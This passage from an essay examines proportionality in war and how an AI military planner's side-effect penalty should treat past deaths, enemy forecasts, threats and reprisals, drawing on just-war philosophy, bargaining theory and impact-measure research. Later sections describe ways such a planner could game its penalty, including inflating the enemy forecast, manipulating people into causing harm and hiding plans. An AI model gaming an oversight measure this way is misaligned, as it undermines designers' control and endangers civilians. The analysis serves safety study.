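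### Deaths already caused

Governments face a version of this choice when a war goes worse than they expected and they have to decide whether the people already killed count against going on. In *Ending Wars* (2018), Darrel Moellendorf calls the morality of ending wars *jus ex bello*, a counterpart to the older Latin terms for the ethics of starting and conducting them.

The best-known test case comes from McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*. Achieving a just cause would justify killing at most 1,000 innocent civilians as a side effect, and at the outset all the evidence indicates that this will be enough. The army kills 1,000 and hasn't achieved its aim. Reliable evidence now shows that it can do so by killing no more than another 500. (McMahan adds matching numbers of soldiers on the just side.)

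On what McMahan calls the Quota View, the original limit covers the whole war, so the army must stop even if victory would require only one more death. On the Prospective View, past deaths don't count. The cause would have justified 1,000 deaths and victory now requires 500 more, so the army may go on.

McMahan was drawn to the Quota View until the philosopher Victor Tadros talked him out of it with a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. Assume that a bystander may kill two people to save the five, but not three. She pulls a switch to divert the trolley toward a single person, but the switch malfunctions, killing two people beside the track and leaving the trolley on course. She repairs the switch. If she pulls it again, her two attempts will have killed three people. Yet she faces the same choice as at the start, between one death and five, and McMahan thinks she may pull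 it.

McMahan then imagines that someone else repairs the switch. It seems odd to forbid this second bystander to kill one person in saving five just because a stranger has already killed two. By the same reasoning, if the first army went home, another state could permissibly fight for the same cause in a war that would kill 500 people. McMahan sees no moral difference between that war and the first army continuing to fight.

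He accepts that a war with 1,500 such deaths is disproportionate as a whole. But the war was already disproportionate when the first 1,000 people had died for nothing, and stopping wouldn't change that. David Rodin had reached a similar conclusion in *Ending War* (2011), using an example in which the limit is 1,000 deaths, 500 people have already died, and winning would take 700 more deaths. Winning would make the war disproportionate by 200 deaths, while withdrawing would mean that 500 people had died without any gain. Rodin thinks both are wrong and withdrawing is arguably worse. He compares the army to a squatter who accidentally sets fire to the house he is occupying. The squatter has no right to be there, but he ought to stay and put out the fire.

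Rodin later called this kind of situation *The War Trap* (2015). A government can be permitted to contribute to a project that is unjust overall, because the remaining part is justified when judged from that point on.

### How many more may die

Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, puts the competing views into one formula:

CB = OB − L · x

OB is the original budget, the number of innocent deaths the cause could justify at the outset. L is the number already lost, x is the share of those losses that counts, and CB is the current budget. In Uzan's example, a country can save 50,000 people, the original budget is 10,000 deaths, and 10,000 people have died without the country achieving its goal.

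| View | x | Deaths still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | 100% | 0 |
| Discount | 80% | 2,000 |
| Prospect | 0% | 10,000 |
| Addition | −20% | 12,000 |

Prospect is another name for the Prospective View. Addition builds on McMahan's suggestion that victory partly redeems the deaths of those who died for it, as when a dead soldier's parents take comfort in the outcome. If so, past losses are an extra reason to keep fighting. McMahan mostly limits this to harm to people who are liable to it, such as soldiers fighting for an unjust cause, while Uzan thinks it could also justify a small number of innocent deaths. Addition looks like the worst of the four for a planner, because every failed assault would increase the harm the planner may cause in the next one.

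The case for Discount comes from Seth Lazar's *Moral Sunk Costs* (2018), though Uzan's formula doesn't quite capture it. Lazar objects to Quota with a case in which pulling a lever sends a trolley either to a halt or around a loop, where it kills one person and returns. Suppose it has gone around once, and the person now on the loop would lose only a finger. Quota forbids pulling the lever again, even though doing so might save five people. Lazar objects to Prospect because, if the odds stay the same, it allows pulling the lever forever. He thinks the reasons to pursue the goal weaken as the deaths mount but never fall below a certain level, so a small risk for a large benefit is always permissible. In Uzan's formula with x at 80 percent, the budget reaches zero after 12,500 deaths, after which the formula forbids even the loss of a finger.

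Lazar's worry about Prospect is now called the iteration problem. In McMahan's version, an army kills 800 civilians, finds that it can't win within its limit of 1,000, and starts again with a new limit of 1,000. In principle, it could repeat this any number of times.

Uzan replies that long runs of failure are very unlikely if each attempt has a reasonable chance of success. If each pull of Lazar's lever succeeds with probability p, the expected number of deaths before success is (1 − p) / p. With even odds, that is one death, which saving five people is just enough to justify, and the chance of 100 or more deaths is one in 2¹⁰⁰. If p is 10 percent, the expected number is nine, so a person who followed Prospect correctly would never pull the lever. Uzan attributes endless wars to leaders who overestimate their chances, and adds that leaders can also abuse Quota by declaring at the outset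 that the cause is worth almost any sacrifice.

One of his figures understates the death toll. He imagines a defender who kills 10,000 of an invader's soldiers in each battle and has an even chance of winning each time, and he gives the expected toll under Prospect as 15,000. The probabilities he lists give an expected toll of 20,000, twice what Quota would allow.

The reply also assumes that the odds are known, as they are for a lever but not for a war. McMahan and Uzan both say that repeated failure should lower a government's trust in its own forecasts, and an invented case shows how much this matters. Suppose recovering the province could justify 5,000 deaths and each push causes 1,000. On its own, a push is worth making if its chance of success is at least 20 percent. The planner initially thinks it equally likely that every push has a 50 percent chance of success and that every push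 has a 5 percent chance.

| Failed pushes so far | Estimated chance of the next one | Deaths so far | Go on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5% | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 20.5% | 1,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 14.8% | 2,000 | No |

This planner ignores past deaths but still stops with 3,000 of the original budget left, because it lowers its estimate of success after failures. A planner that kept its estimate at 50 percent would never stop. Prospect is therefore only as safe as its forecasts, and an army shouldn't let the planner that made the failed forecasts be the only judge of the next one.

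Rodin proposes that a government should need stronger evidence to continue on a revised estimate than it needed to begin. Professional soldiers, he writes, have a can-do attitude that often leads them to believe one more push will succeed. Uzan adds what he calls retrospective duties. Before leaders decide anything, they must find out why the original estimate was wrong and whether someone was negligent or lying. Both proposals require a planner to keep a record of every forecast it made and how it turned out. A stepwise penalty doesn't need this record, and a designer might not think to keep it.

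### A reference state is not a budget

Prospect looks like the stepwise baseline, since both begin from the present, and Quota looks like inaction from the outset. They match as long as the designer uses the penalty as a limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 deaths. A failed assault has raised h from 16,000 to 17,000, and another would recover the province and raise it to 17,500. The new assault adds 500 deaths measured from the latest decision, so the rule allows it, as under Prospect. The total measured from the outset is 1,500, so the rule forbids the new assault, as under Quota.

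The similarity disappears without the limit. With the signed measure and a baseline of inaction from the outset, continuing has a penalty of 1,500 and stopping has a penalty of 1,000. With the stepwise baseline, the penalties are 500 and zero. The difference is 500 in both cases, so the planner makes the same choice with either baseline. Supporters of Quota and Prospect disagree about this choice.

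A baseline is a reference state that fixes where the counting starts, whereas a budget is a ceiling on the total. The 1,000 people who died in the failed assault are dead in both futures, so they can't affect the difference between the two, but they can affect whether the total has reached that ceiling. A designer who agrees with Quota therefore can't implement it by choosing a baseline, and has to build a budget that carries over from one decision to the next.

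Quota's defenders also count deaths differently. According to Uzan, Moellendorf thinks that only Quota treats everyone who dies in the war as equal, whether they die at the beginning or the end. He counts the people killed, while h also subtracts the people the campaign saves. If a planner has saved 1,000 people and killed 1,000, h does not change, but a Quota theorist would say that the planner has used up its whole allowance.

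The two debates differ again when someone replaces the planner. The baseline of inaction from the outset starts at deployment, so if an army installed a new version after every failed assault, the count of killings would restart each time, even if the army had asked for a limit on the whole war. McMahan's point about the second state suggests that the new planner may ignore its predecessor's killings when it decides whether 500 more are worth it. But McMahan was judging whether to continue. A ceiling meant to restrain an army should count all the army's killings in the war, including those planned by earlier versions of the software.

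Some people think the past matters in a way that none of these totals can represent. In *Proportionality, Psychic Harm, and the Day After*, Walen asked whether Israel's war in Gaza might be proportionate once fear of future attacks counts as a harm. A reader objected that Israel has a special duty of care toward Palestinians, a point the reader credited to the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward, and that Walen had left out what Palestinians suffered before October 2023. Walen answered that proportionality is forward-looking. In his view, a special duty could require soldiers to accept more risk to avoid unnecessary harm, but earlier suffering bears on justice in general and not on this calculation. If the reader is right, a government that had blockaded the province for years would owe its people more than a neutral rescuer would. The designer would have to put that duty into the weights,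 because harm that was complete before the system started appears in both the outcome and either inaction baseline.

### One attack at a time

The law of armed conflict also restarts the comparison. Its proportionality rule forbids commanders to launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Stanford Law School's *Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* contrasts judgments about war crimes, which concern particular strikes or operations, with the law on resorting to force, which requires looking at the whole war.

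Suppose an army carries out 200 attacks, each of which destroys a gun and kills ten civilians. A lawyer who reviews the attacks one by one may find every one proportionate. In these reviews, the lawyer never considers the 2,000 deaths together, or whether destroying 200 guns brought the province any closer to recovery. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) warns that a series of attacks that are proportionate from the attacker's point of view could conceal a broader attack on civilians.

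Reviewing each attack separately can also misattribute or miss harm that several attacks cause together. If a town has three power stations, any one of which can keep the water running, destroying two of them does little harm, but destroying the third leaves the town without water. With a good rollout, the stepwise baseline would attribute all of the harm to the third attack. If the forecast is poor and covers only the people near the blast, no review will count the thirst at all. A baseline of inaction from the outset would attribute the harm to the three attacks together, which is closer to the truth if the same planner ordered all of them.

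The law does have a test for the campaign as a whole. Just Security's *Enough Self Defense and Proportionality in the Israel Hamas Conflict*, citing a 2018 report by a committee of the International Law Association, holds that a state acting in self-defense must weigh the harm its force causes against its legitimate aims, and must give up even a legitimate aim if the harm outweighs it. It is much less clear how to apply this test than how to review a single strike. Just Security's *Assessing Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* describes the principle as unsettled and reports that some people measure Israel's campaign against the attack that provoked it, while others measure it against the aim of eliminating Hamas. A designer therefore has a fairly well-understood rule to program for single attacks, but would have to choose the limit for the whole campaign without one.

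## Predicting the enemy in the war that is not fought

A limit on a whole campaign usually depends on how many people would die if the army stopped. In the invented province that figure has been 16,000, which relies on a forecast of the enemy's actions. In the earlier formulas, N(s) is the state that follows s if the planner's side takes the no-op. That works for a conveyor belt, which doesn't react to anyone. In a war, the next state also depends on the enemy's action e, so the designer needs N(s, e). Both inaction baselines are undefined until the designer specifies where e comes from. Using the human staff's plan as the default doesn't avoid this problem, because the enemy would respond to that plan too.

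### Three ways to fill in the enemy's moves

The simplest method is to replay what the enemy did. After the war, the designer takes the record of the enemy's moves against the campaign and simulates them with the planner's side standing still. Before the war there is no record, so the planner has to replay the moves it predicts. Replay works for a drought, which comes whatever the army does, but not for an enemy who was responding to the campaign. If the campaign succeeds, the record ends with the enemy retreating, so in the replay the enemy retreats from an army that never advanced. Few people die in that baseline, so the campaign gets little credit for driving the enemy out.

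Replay violates what philosophers call cotenability, the requirement that the assumptions in a counterfactual be consistent with one another. One example in Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015) is Robert Fogel's estimate of how the American economy would have grown without railroads. Fogel assumed that people would have developed the car instead, but Jon Elster pointed out that the technology behind the car would also have made railroads possible.

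A designer can instead hold the enemy's policy fixed and let the enemy react. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as "attack wherever the line is thin". This method requires a model of the whole rule, including the parts the enemy has never used. An enemy that has been under attack for six months has revealed little about what it would do if the attacks ended. Levy notes that documents sometimes show what leaders intended to do in different situations, though scholars have to read them critically. The method also assumes that the enemy keeps the same rule after its opponent stops for good, even though it would then have good reason to change it.

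The third method lets the enemy choose its best response to the halt. The designer then needs to know the enemy's aims, such as how much it values the land, its soldiers' lives and its reputation abroad. Small errors in these estimates can greatly change the predicted number of deaths. Suppose the designer estimates that the enemy values halting at 10 and pushing on at 9.9. The enemy's best response is then to halt, and 11,500 civilians die over the twelve months. If the enemy really values pushing on at 10.1, it pushes on and 22,000 die.

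How the enemy reacts will also depend on why it thinks the guns have gone quiet. Levy similarly argues that if the 1914 assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand had failed, Austria-Hungary's response would have depended on whether the gunman missed, killed the archduke's wife instead, or never fired. An enemy facing a silent army might suspect a ceasefire order, a shortage of shells or a computer failure, and it is more likely to keep advancing if it suspects a shortage or a failure. A baseline in which the planner does nothing therefore needs to include a cause for the inaction that the enemy can see.

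### When the best response depends on a guess

Even a designer who knew the enemy's aims exactly might not get a single baseline. Suppose that after the halt, the army can either stand down or rearm for a new offensive, while the enemy can either halt or push on. These payoffs are invented, with the enemy's first:

| | Army stands down | Army rearms |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy halts | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Enemy pushes on | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

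An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. The enemy does best to halt if it expects the army to stand down, and the army then does best to stand down. But the enemy does best to push on if it expects the army to rearm, and the army then does best to rearm. Both pairs are equilibria, with 11,500 deaths in one and 22,000 in the other, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur.

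Defining a halted army as one that stands down determines what the army does, but not what the enemy expects. With these payoffs, the enemy pushes on whenever it thinks the army has less than an even chance of standing down. Two enemies with identical aims could therefore respond differently to the same halt if one is more suspicious.

Levy observes that many classes of games have several equilibria, which he treats as plausible alternative worlds. A designer who can't rule out any of them has to assign each a probability.

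### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the enemy pushes on if the planner's side stops. The expected number of deaths in the baseline is

b = 11,500 + 10,500p

The figure of 16,000 is based on p = 3/7, or about 43 percent. The planner's campaign results in 14,000 deaths, so its signed penalty is 2,500 − 10,500p, which is zero when p = 5/21, or about 24 percent.

| Chance that the enemy pushes on | Deaths in baseline | Signed penalty of the campaign |
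|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11,500 | +2,500 |
| 24% | 14,000 | 0 |
| 43% | 16,000 | −2,000 |
| 100% | 22,000 | −8,000 |

Each percentage point of p moves the penalty by 105 deaths, so a ten-point change moves it slightly more than choosing between this campaign and the one with 13,000 deaths. That campaign breaks even when p is about 14 percent.

The forecast also changes what λ does. Suppose, as before, that recovering the province earns 100 points. The campaign scores 100 − λ(2,500 − 10,500p), while stopping scores zero. If the enemy is certain to halt, any λ above 0.04 makes the planner stop. If p is above 24 percent, raising λ increases the campaign's score, so no λ makes the planner stop. A designer who raises λ out of caution could therefore make the planner favor the campaign more strongly.

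The figure of 16,000 deaths is an average of two very different futures. A signed measure gives the same result whether the designer averages the futures before or after comparing them with the campaign, but a truncated measure does not. The campaign's truncated penalty is zero against the average. The penalty is 2,500 against the future in which the enemy halts and zero against the one in which it pushes on, for an average of about 1,430. Averaging after the comparison therefore penalizes the campaign for the chance that it was unnecessary.

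The figure of 11,500 assumes that an enemy that halts stays halted all year. Levy warns about "redirecting counterfactuals", in which later events return history to its original course. People often cite the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as a cause of escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if one was missed, another would come along. If a halted enemy has a 20 percent chance of finding a pretext to resume, and 18,000 people die when it does, halting leads to 12,800 deaths on average. The campaign's break-even probability then drops from 24 to 13 percent.

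### An enemy that knows the rule

An enemy that learns how the penalty works can try to change the baseline. Suppose the enemy knows that the planner may fight only if its campaign has a signed penalty of zero or less.

The enemy could promise to halt and leave civilians alone if the army stops. If the promise lowers p from 43 percent to 10 percent, the baseline falls to 12,550 deaths and the campaign's penalty becomes +1,450. The rule now forbids the campaign, and the enemy keeps the province without a fight. If the promise was false, the civilians no longer have the army's protection when they need it.

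A sincere promise has the same effect. In that case the rule works as specified, because surrender really does lead to fewer deaths. But the count gives no weight to living under occupation, or to the likelihood that an enemy who wins one province this way will try for another. Lucas makes a similar objection, that counting lives leaves out sovereignty and deterrence. A designer who wants the planner to be able to resist an invader who would kill few people if unopposed has to add both to the measure.

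A threat to massacre civilians after a surrender has the opposite effect. Suppose the enemy's leaders vow to purge the province, so that pushing on would cause 36,000 deaths instead of 22,000. With p still at 3/7, the baseline rises from 16,000 to 22,000, and a campaign that causes 21,000 deaths passes the rule. A careful enemy would avoid such a vow because it permits heavier attacks on its own troops. But leaders may make one to please their supporters, or because they want the planner's side to disgrace itself. The planner's own government would have reason to publicize the vow, and perhaps to exaggerate it.

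The enemy gains more by threatening to kill civilians if the army keeps fighting, because this threat adds expected deaths to the campaign without changing the baseline. If the planner expects 5,000 reprisal killings, the campaign's penalty rises from −2,000 to +3,000 and the rule forbids it. This assumes that reprisals should count against the planner, which is a separate question.

Keeping the rule secret would help for a while, but the enemy could work out much of it by watching how the army reacts to each promise and threat.

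### Who sets the forecast

The planner also gains if the forecast puts too many deaths in the baseline. Raising p from 43 percent to 60 adds 1,800 deaths to the baseline, and a plan with 17,000 deaths then counts as better than stopping. With a signed penalty, the higher forecast makes every plan that involves fighting look better compared with a halt. It can also hide the difference between a careful plan and a brutal one if the penalty is truncated.

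If training adjusts the whole system to raise its score, including its forecast of the enemy, training will favor pessimism about the enemy, even if the planner isn't trying to deceive anyone. Governments have the same bias for different reasons. Levy writes that leaders defend their policies by stressing the disasters that the alternatives would have caused, and he warns against "counterfactuals of convenience" that support what someone already wants to believe.

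This bias is hard to correct from experience. Everyone sees the mistake when an army stops because of a low forecast and the enemy then overruns the province, but if the army fights because of a high forecast, nobody finds out whether the enemy would have halted. A planner that learned only from visible mistakes would therefore tend to raise its estimate of p over the years.

The obvious remedy is to have outside analysts set p before they see any of the planner's proposals, much as Chen's insurance contract fixes the safe default in advance. This removes the planner's direct incentive, but the analysts may work for a government that wants the war. They may also reasonably disagree. Levy describes a dispute over whether the First World War would have happened without the archduke's assassination. Richard Ned Lebow thinks it almost certainly would not have, while Paul Schroeder thinks avoiding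 the war would have required too many other changes.

If the analysts' estimates of p run from 15 to 45 percent, the penalty for the campaign with 14,000 deaths runs from +925 to −2,225, so even its sign is uncertain. A cautious designer could test plans at the low end, where the baseline is 13,075 deaths. That campaign would then fail, and the one with 13,000 deaths would narrowly pass. Testing at the low end limits what a planner can gain by exaggerating p, but it also makes the enemy's promises more effective, because the enemy has to convince only the most trusting analyst.

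Outside analysts also can't prevent the planner from making the forecast come true. If the planner shells the enemy's capital and p really rises from 3/7 to 5/7, an honest update raises the baseline to 19,000 deaths, and a plan with 18,500 deaths becomes acceptable. Keeping the original forecast avoids rewarding this provocation, but the baseline then stays the same even if the enemy changes government or makes a genuine offer of peace.

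### Threats, offers and the expected course of events

When the enemy offers to spare civilians in return for the province, the designer has to decide whether to treat that as good news. Philosophers have discussed similar proposals since Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that a threat proposes to make someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer proposes to make them better off if they agree. Telling the two apart requires a baseline. Nozick considered both the course of events people would normally expect and the course morality requires.

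What normally happens and what morality requires usually coincide. A passerby expects not to be shot for keeping their money, and morality requires the same, so "your money or your life" is a threat by either standard. The two standards differ in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if, and only if, the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick's test is to use whichever course the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

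If the enemy in the province has been shelling towns every day and now proposes to stop in return for surrender, it is in the same position as the slave owner. Its proposal is an offer when compared with another year of shelling. But Nozick's test uses the baseline the civilians would prefer, which is a year without shelling, so the proposal counts as a threat.

The penalty's baseline should include the enemy's expected conduct, however wrongful, because the designer needs to find out what the planner changes. If the baseline were instead the morally required course of events, in which the enemy obeys the law and withdraws, a defensive war would have no wrongful harm to prevent, as in Hurka's example of the dictator. Nozick uses the morally required course to assess the party that makes the proposal, whereas the penalty assesses the party that receives it.

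But the expected course of events can change. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's version of this objection. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but this is only a poorer offer, not a threat. An enemy could exploit changing expectations by shelling a town every day for a month. Everyone would then expect shelling, and a return to the enemy's earlier restraint would look like a concession.

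Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is what would have happened without the proposer's intervention. A designer could apply this by estimating p as though the enemy had never made its promise, so the baseline would stay at 16,000 deaths. But if the promise was sincere and the true figure is 12,550, the planner fights a campaign that kills 1,450 more people than accepting would. It is also unclear how much to subtract. Removing only the announcement leaves the shelling in place, while removing the whole invasion means assuming a lawful enemy again.

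Others have questioned how much the baseline itself matters. Kiener reports Daniel Lyons's objection to letting the recipient's preference decide, which is especially hard to do when the recipients are a million people who disagree. David Zimmerman held that even an offer can coerce if the person making it keeps the recipient from a better situation, for example by offering a badly paid job while preventing the recipient from finding other work. A besieging army that offers food in return for surrender does the same. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes. Focusing on the coercer instead suggests, as a simple precaution, discounting any party's promise to remove a danger it is causing.

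### A reference point the enemy cannot move

Economists and game theorists have studied a similar problem in bargaining. If two sides fail to reach a deal, each gets what the theory calls its disagreement payoff. The Nash bargaining solution selects the deal that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. A side that can credibly make the other's disagreement payoff worse can generally get a better deal.

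In 1953, John Nash proposed letting both sides choose what they would do if talks failed, knowing how their choices would affect the deal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes this "threat game" and reports Nash's proof that its disagreement point exists and is unique in his two-player game. This solves the problem of several possible reference points, but makes threats part of the reference. One of Nash's axioms is that losing options can't help a player, so gaining an option can't hurt the player who gains it, even if it is a new way to harm the other side.

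*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by Diffractor, shows that when players can pay each other and split the gains equally, this gives both of them a reason to invent worse threats, even if they never carry them out. Suppose one player acquires an option that it doesn't care about, but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The first player can then demand $500 for not using it.

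Diffractor would break the axiom and count only what each side would do for its own sake if talks failed. In the province, this would remove the enemy's vow to purge civilians from the baseline if the purge would gain the enemy nothing, and the figure for pushing on would return to 22,000 deaths. If the enemy wants the land empty, the purge rightly stays in the baseline. The designer has to know the enemy's aims to use this method, and Diffractor concedes that it generally leaves a set of possible fallback points with no principled way to choose among them.

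A commenter on the post adds that an agent free to choose its policy in advance can commit to a threat it would otherwise have no reason to carry out. An enemy could do this by giving local commanders standing orders to retaliate. The massacre would then really follow a halt, so a baseline that left it out would be wrong. The commenter also suggests basing the disagreement point on the observed results of failed negotiations, since nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid.

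*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) uses no fixed disagreement point. If the players can't agree, a fair draw selects one of them to choose any feasible outcome, except that the chooser may not withhold a benefit it could grant the other player without becoming worse off. An enemy can't gain from inventing a pointless massacre, because this restriction would stop it from choosing one.

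Suppose a designer used the average result of such a draw as the baseline. The planner's side would choose an enemy withdrawal, with 10,500 deaths. If the enemy most wanted to hold the province quietly, it would choose to halt, with 11,500 deaths. The average would be 11,000 and the campaign's penalty +3,000. If the enemy most wanted to push on, the average would be 16,250 and the penalty −2,250. Pointless threats no longer affect the baseline, but the enemy can still influence it by misrepresenting what it wants. The scheme also assumes that both sides would abide by the draw, which no one can enforce in a war, so the average doesn't predict what would follow a halt.

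Ray and Vohra (2024) suggest another way to limit the influence of threats. They study bargaining in which groups of players can threaten to act on their own. They treat such a threat as a constraint on the deal, rather than subtracting it from the payoffs like a disagreement payoff. Suppose three players are dividing 90 points, each would get nothing without a deal, and two of them could secure 50 by leaving together. An equal split already gives those two 60, so their threat changes nothing. If they could secure 70, the division would become 35, 35 and 20.

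Ray and Vohra's result concerns groups dividing a benefit, so it applies to a side-effect penalty only by analogy. A designer could borrow the idea by giving the planner no credit for beating the forecast. The planner would choose the plan with the fewest deaths that recovers the province, and the forecast would only exclude plans that lead to more deaths than stopping would. The enemy's vow to purge the province would raise the limit on deaths from 16,000 to 22,000, but the planner would still prefer the campaign with 13,000 deaths. If the only available campaign resulted in 21,000 deaths, however, the higher limit would still allow it.

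## Who is charged for harm the enemy inflicts

A threat of reprisals can stop a planner only if the planner's penalty includes the reprisals. A perfect forecast would show how many civilians enemy soldiers will kill if the army attacks and how many they will kill if it doesn't, but not whether the penalty should include killings that someone else chooses to commit.

In the invented province, 4,000 more people die during the planner's campaign than in the pre-war year. Suppose the planner's own fire kills 2,500 of them and the enemy kills 1,500. Of the enemy's killings, 900 are reprisals that the campaign provoked, and the other 600 would have happened anyway. A designer could charge the planner for all 4,000 deaths, for the 2,500 from its own fire, or for the 3,400 from its fire and the reprisals together. If provoked killings count at half weight, the charge is 2,950.

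The same figures fit the comparison with stopping, where 16,000 people die. Assume that the enemy causes all 6,000 deaths above the pre-war level in that case. The campaign prevents 5,400 of them and adds 3,400 others:

16,000 − 5,400 + 2,500 + 900 = 14,000

The signed penalty against stopping is therefore still −2,000. The choice of baseline determines that total, and a charging rule sets how much each part of it counts.

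### Restraining people or using them

Alex Turner, one of the inventors of attainable utility, described a dilemma about such rules in 2018. If a penalty covers everyone's effects on the world, the system can lower it by stopping other agents from doing things, which Turner called clinginess. If the penalty exempts other agents' choices, the system can get them to cause the harm instead, which is called scapegoating.

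Turner found the dilemma while trying to exempt other people's choices from the penalty. He compared a world where the machine carries out its plan with one where it does nothing, but a person still acts as though they had seen the plan. If the person reacts by breaking a vase, the vase breaks in both worlds and the machine isn't penalized. The exemption fails if the machine first pushes the vase within the person's reach. In the comparison world the vase is still out of reach and survives, so the machine is penalized for the person's decision.

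Turner therefore made the comparison one step at a time, leaving the machine's earlier actions in place. The machine was then no longer penalized for the person's decision, but neither was it penalized for manipulating the person into it. He came to doubt that any simple rule could separate forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which they happen to break one. Separating the two seems to require a judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

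A baseline that replays the enemy's recorded moves against a halted army similarly avoids charging the planner for harm the enemy inflicts. The enemy's 1,500 killings appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel, so the planner is charged only for the 2,500 killings from its own fire.

A wartime planner that is penalized for every death has a good reason to stop the enemy's killings, but it also has a reason to restrict everyone else. Suppose a year-long curfew would prevent 300 deaths from road accidents and local feuds. The planner's penalty would fall from 4,000 to 3,700, and if only deaths count, confining a million people would add nothing to the penalty. A broader penalty might discourage the curfew, since confinement is also a large effect, but the designer would have to include confinement in it.

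A planner penalized only for harm from its own fire has the opposite fault. It might have to choose between shelling an enemy patrol, which would kill five civilians, and ambushing the patrol near a village where the enemy garrison will shoot 40 hostages in reprisal. The planner would favor the ambush because it carries no penalty, even if nothing in the planner's objective rewards the hostages' deaths.

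Turner later proposed attainable utility, which tracks the system's own abilities instead of its effects on the world. He argued that agents with this penalty have no incentive to scapegoat and little reason to be clingy, because doing nothing always keeps the penalty at its minimum. But he also listed ways to game the measure, including hiding a plan from people or dampening their reactions to it. To prevent such gaming, he proposed penalizing actions that don't advance the task, which he supported with informal arguments rather than a proof. The ambush would pass that check because it advances the campaign.

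Attainable utility avoids the dilemma partly because it doesn't count the deaths. The planner may be just as able to pursue its other goals after the garrison has shot the hostages. Once a designer adds civilian deaths to the measure, someone must again decide whose killings to include.

### Harm that passes through another person's choice

Just war theorists have tried to say when another person's wrongful choice reduces an army's responsibility. Hurka (2005), in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, starts with a country under attack from its eastern neighbor. It knows that a successful defense will show its western neighbor how useful an army is, leading to an arms race and a war further west. Hurka doubts that this war counts heavily against the defense. He also doubts that it counts heavily against a person's self-defense if the attacker then takes out his frustration on weaker victims.

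In other cases, people die because of their own choices. If a just war will provoke fanatics into suicide attacks, Hurka finds it hard to believe that the bombers' own deaths could make the war disproportionate. Civilians who volunteer as shields around a military base also take on some responsibility for their deaths. Their lives still matter, so an army should attack an equally valuable, unshielded base instead if it can.

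People disagree much more about victims who had no choice. Hurka says that the bombing of Iraq in 1991 initially killed about 2,000 civilians, and that many more died later, especially because of damage to water filtration plants. The Iraqi government could have prevented some of those later deaths with faster repairs. Critics of the sanctions that followed blamed them for the deaths of 500,000 children, while defenders blamed Saddam Hussein for not complying with the ceasefire terms. Hurka writes that the sanctions could be either unobjectionable or grossly disproportionate, depending on how much those deaths are discounted.

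Hurka rejects the view that someone else's wrongful choice removes all responsibility for the resulting harm. On that view, because an aggressor is wrong to resist a just war, the aggressor alone would be responsible for every death in the war, and proportionality would forbid nothing. NATO would have been permitted to fight the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 even if it knew that nuclear war would follow. Hurka thinks the opposite view, which counts every resulting harm in full, might be correct, but he questions how it treats suicide bombers and voluntary shields.

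One intermediate rule he considers would discount a harm if the person who makes the choice is also the victim, or if the choice affects only how much harm our own act does and doesn't start a new harmful process. An enemy's failure to repair a waterworks meets the second condition, but a Soviet nuclear response doesn't.

By this rule, reprisals in the province would count in full, because the garrison starts a new process of killing and the victims don't choose it. Some of the planner's own damage might count for less. If 500 of the 2,500 deaths from its fire are cholera deaths that the occupiers could have prevented by repairing a pumping station, and these count half, the charge is 2,000 + 250 + 900 = 3,150. The rule is almost the reverse of one that discounts reprisals and counts all the planner's own damage in full.

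In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka explains why both sides have a case but doesn't choose between their rules. One side holds that an army should take the world as it finds it, and that whether its attack will kill civilians matters far more than how they came to be in danger. The other holds that enemies shouldn't gain protection by being worse people. Hurka also warns against treating responsibility as a fixed amount to divide up, since a harm can be wholly one party's fault and also wholly another's. The planner therefore can't leave out 900 reprisals just because the garrison is fully to blame for them.

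### Reprisals as blackmail

McMahan (2011), in *Proportionality in the Afghanistan War*, discusses provoked killings. His examples include the Nazis' reprisals against French civilians after Resistance attacks, and Serb forces' intensified expulsion of ethnic Albanians from Kosovo after NATO intervened.

McMahan argues that provoked killings can't have zero weight. If they did, a person could permissibly resist a mugger to save a wallet even when the mugger would react by killing bystanders. But if they had full weight, someone who could kill millions by pressing a button, and would do so whenever anyone opposed him, could make all resistance disproportionate. McMahan calls this moral blackmail. Discounting the killings partially would make the blackmail less effective but wouldn't end it, because the blackmailer could threaten to kill more people.

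McMahan still sees considerable merit in giving full weight to killings by the enemy. He compares two equally effective ways to achieve a just aim, one that kills bystanders directly and one that provokes the enemy into killing different bystanders. He thinks the army should choose whichever leads to fewer killings. Suppose a planner can capture a depot by shelling that kills 400 people or by an ambush that provokes 500 reprisal killings. A rule that gives reprisal killings half weight counts the shelling as 400 deaths and the ambush as 250, so a planner who follows it chooses the ambush and 100 more people die.

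This argument is strong when the choice is between means, but someone who favors a discount could accept it there and still apply the discount when deciding whether to fight at all. McMahan himself thinks the way a harm comes about can matter. In another of his cases, an army kills ten enemy fighters who are also medics, each about to save a civilian nobody else could save. He thinks this might be proportionate even if killing ten bystanders outright would not be. But that army prevents rescues, which is different from provoking murders.

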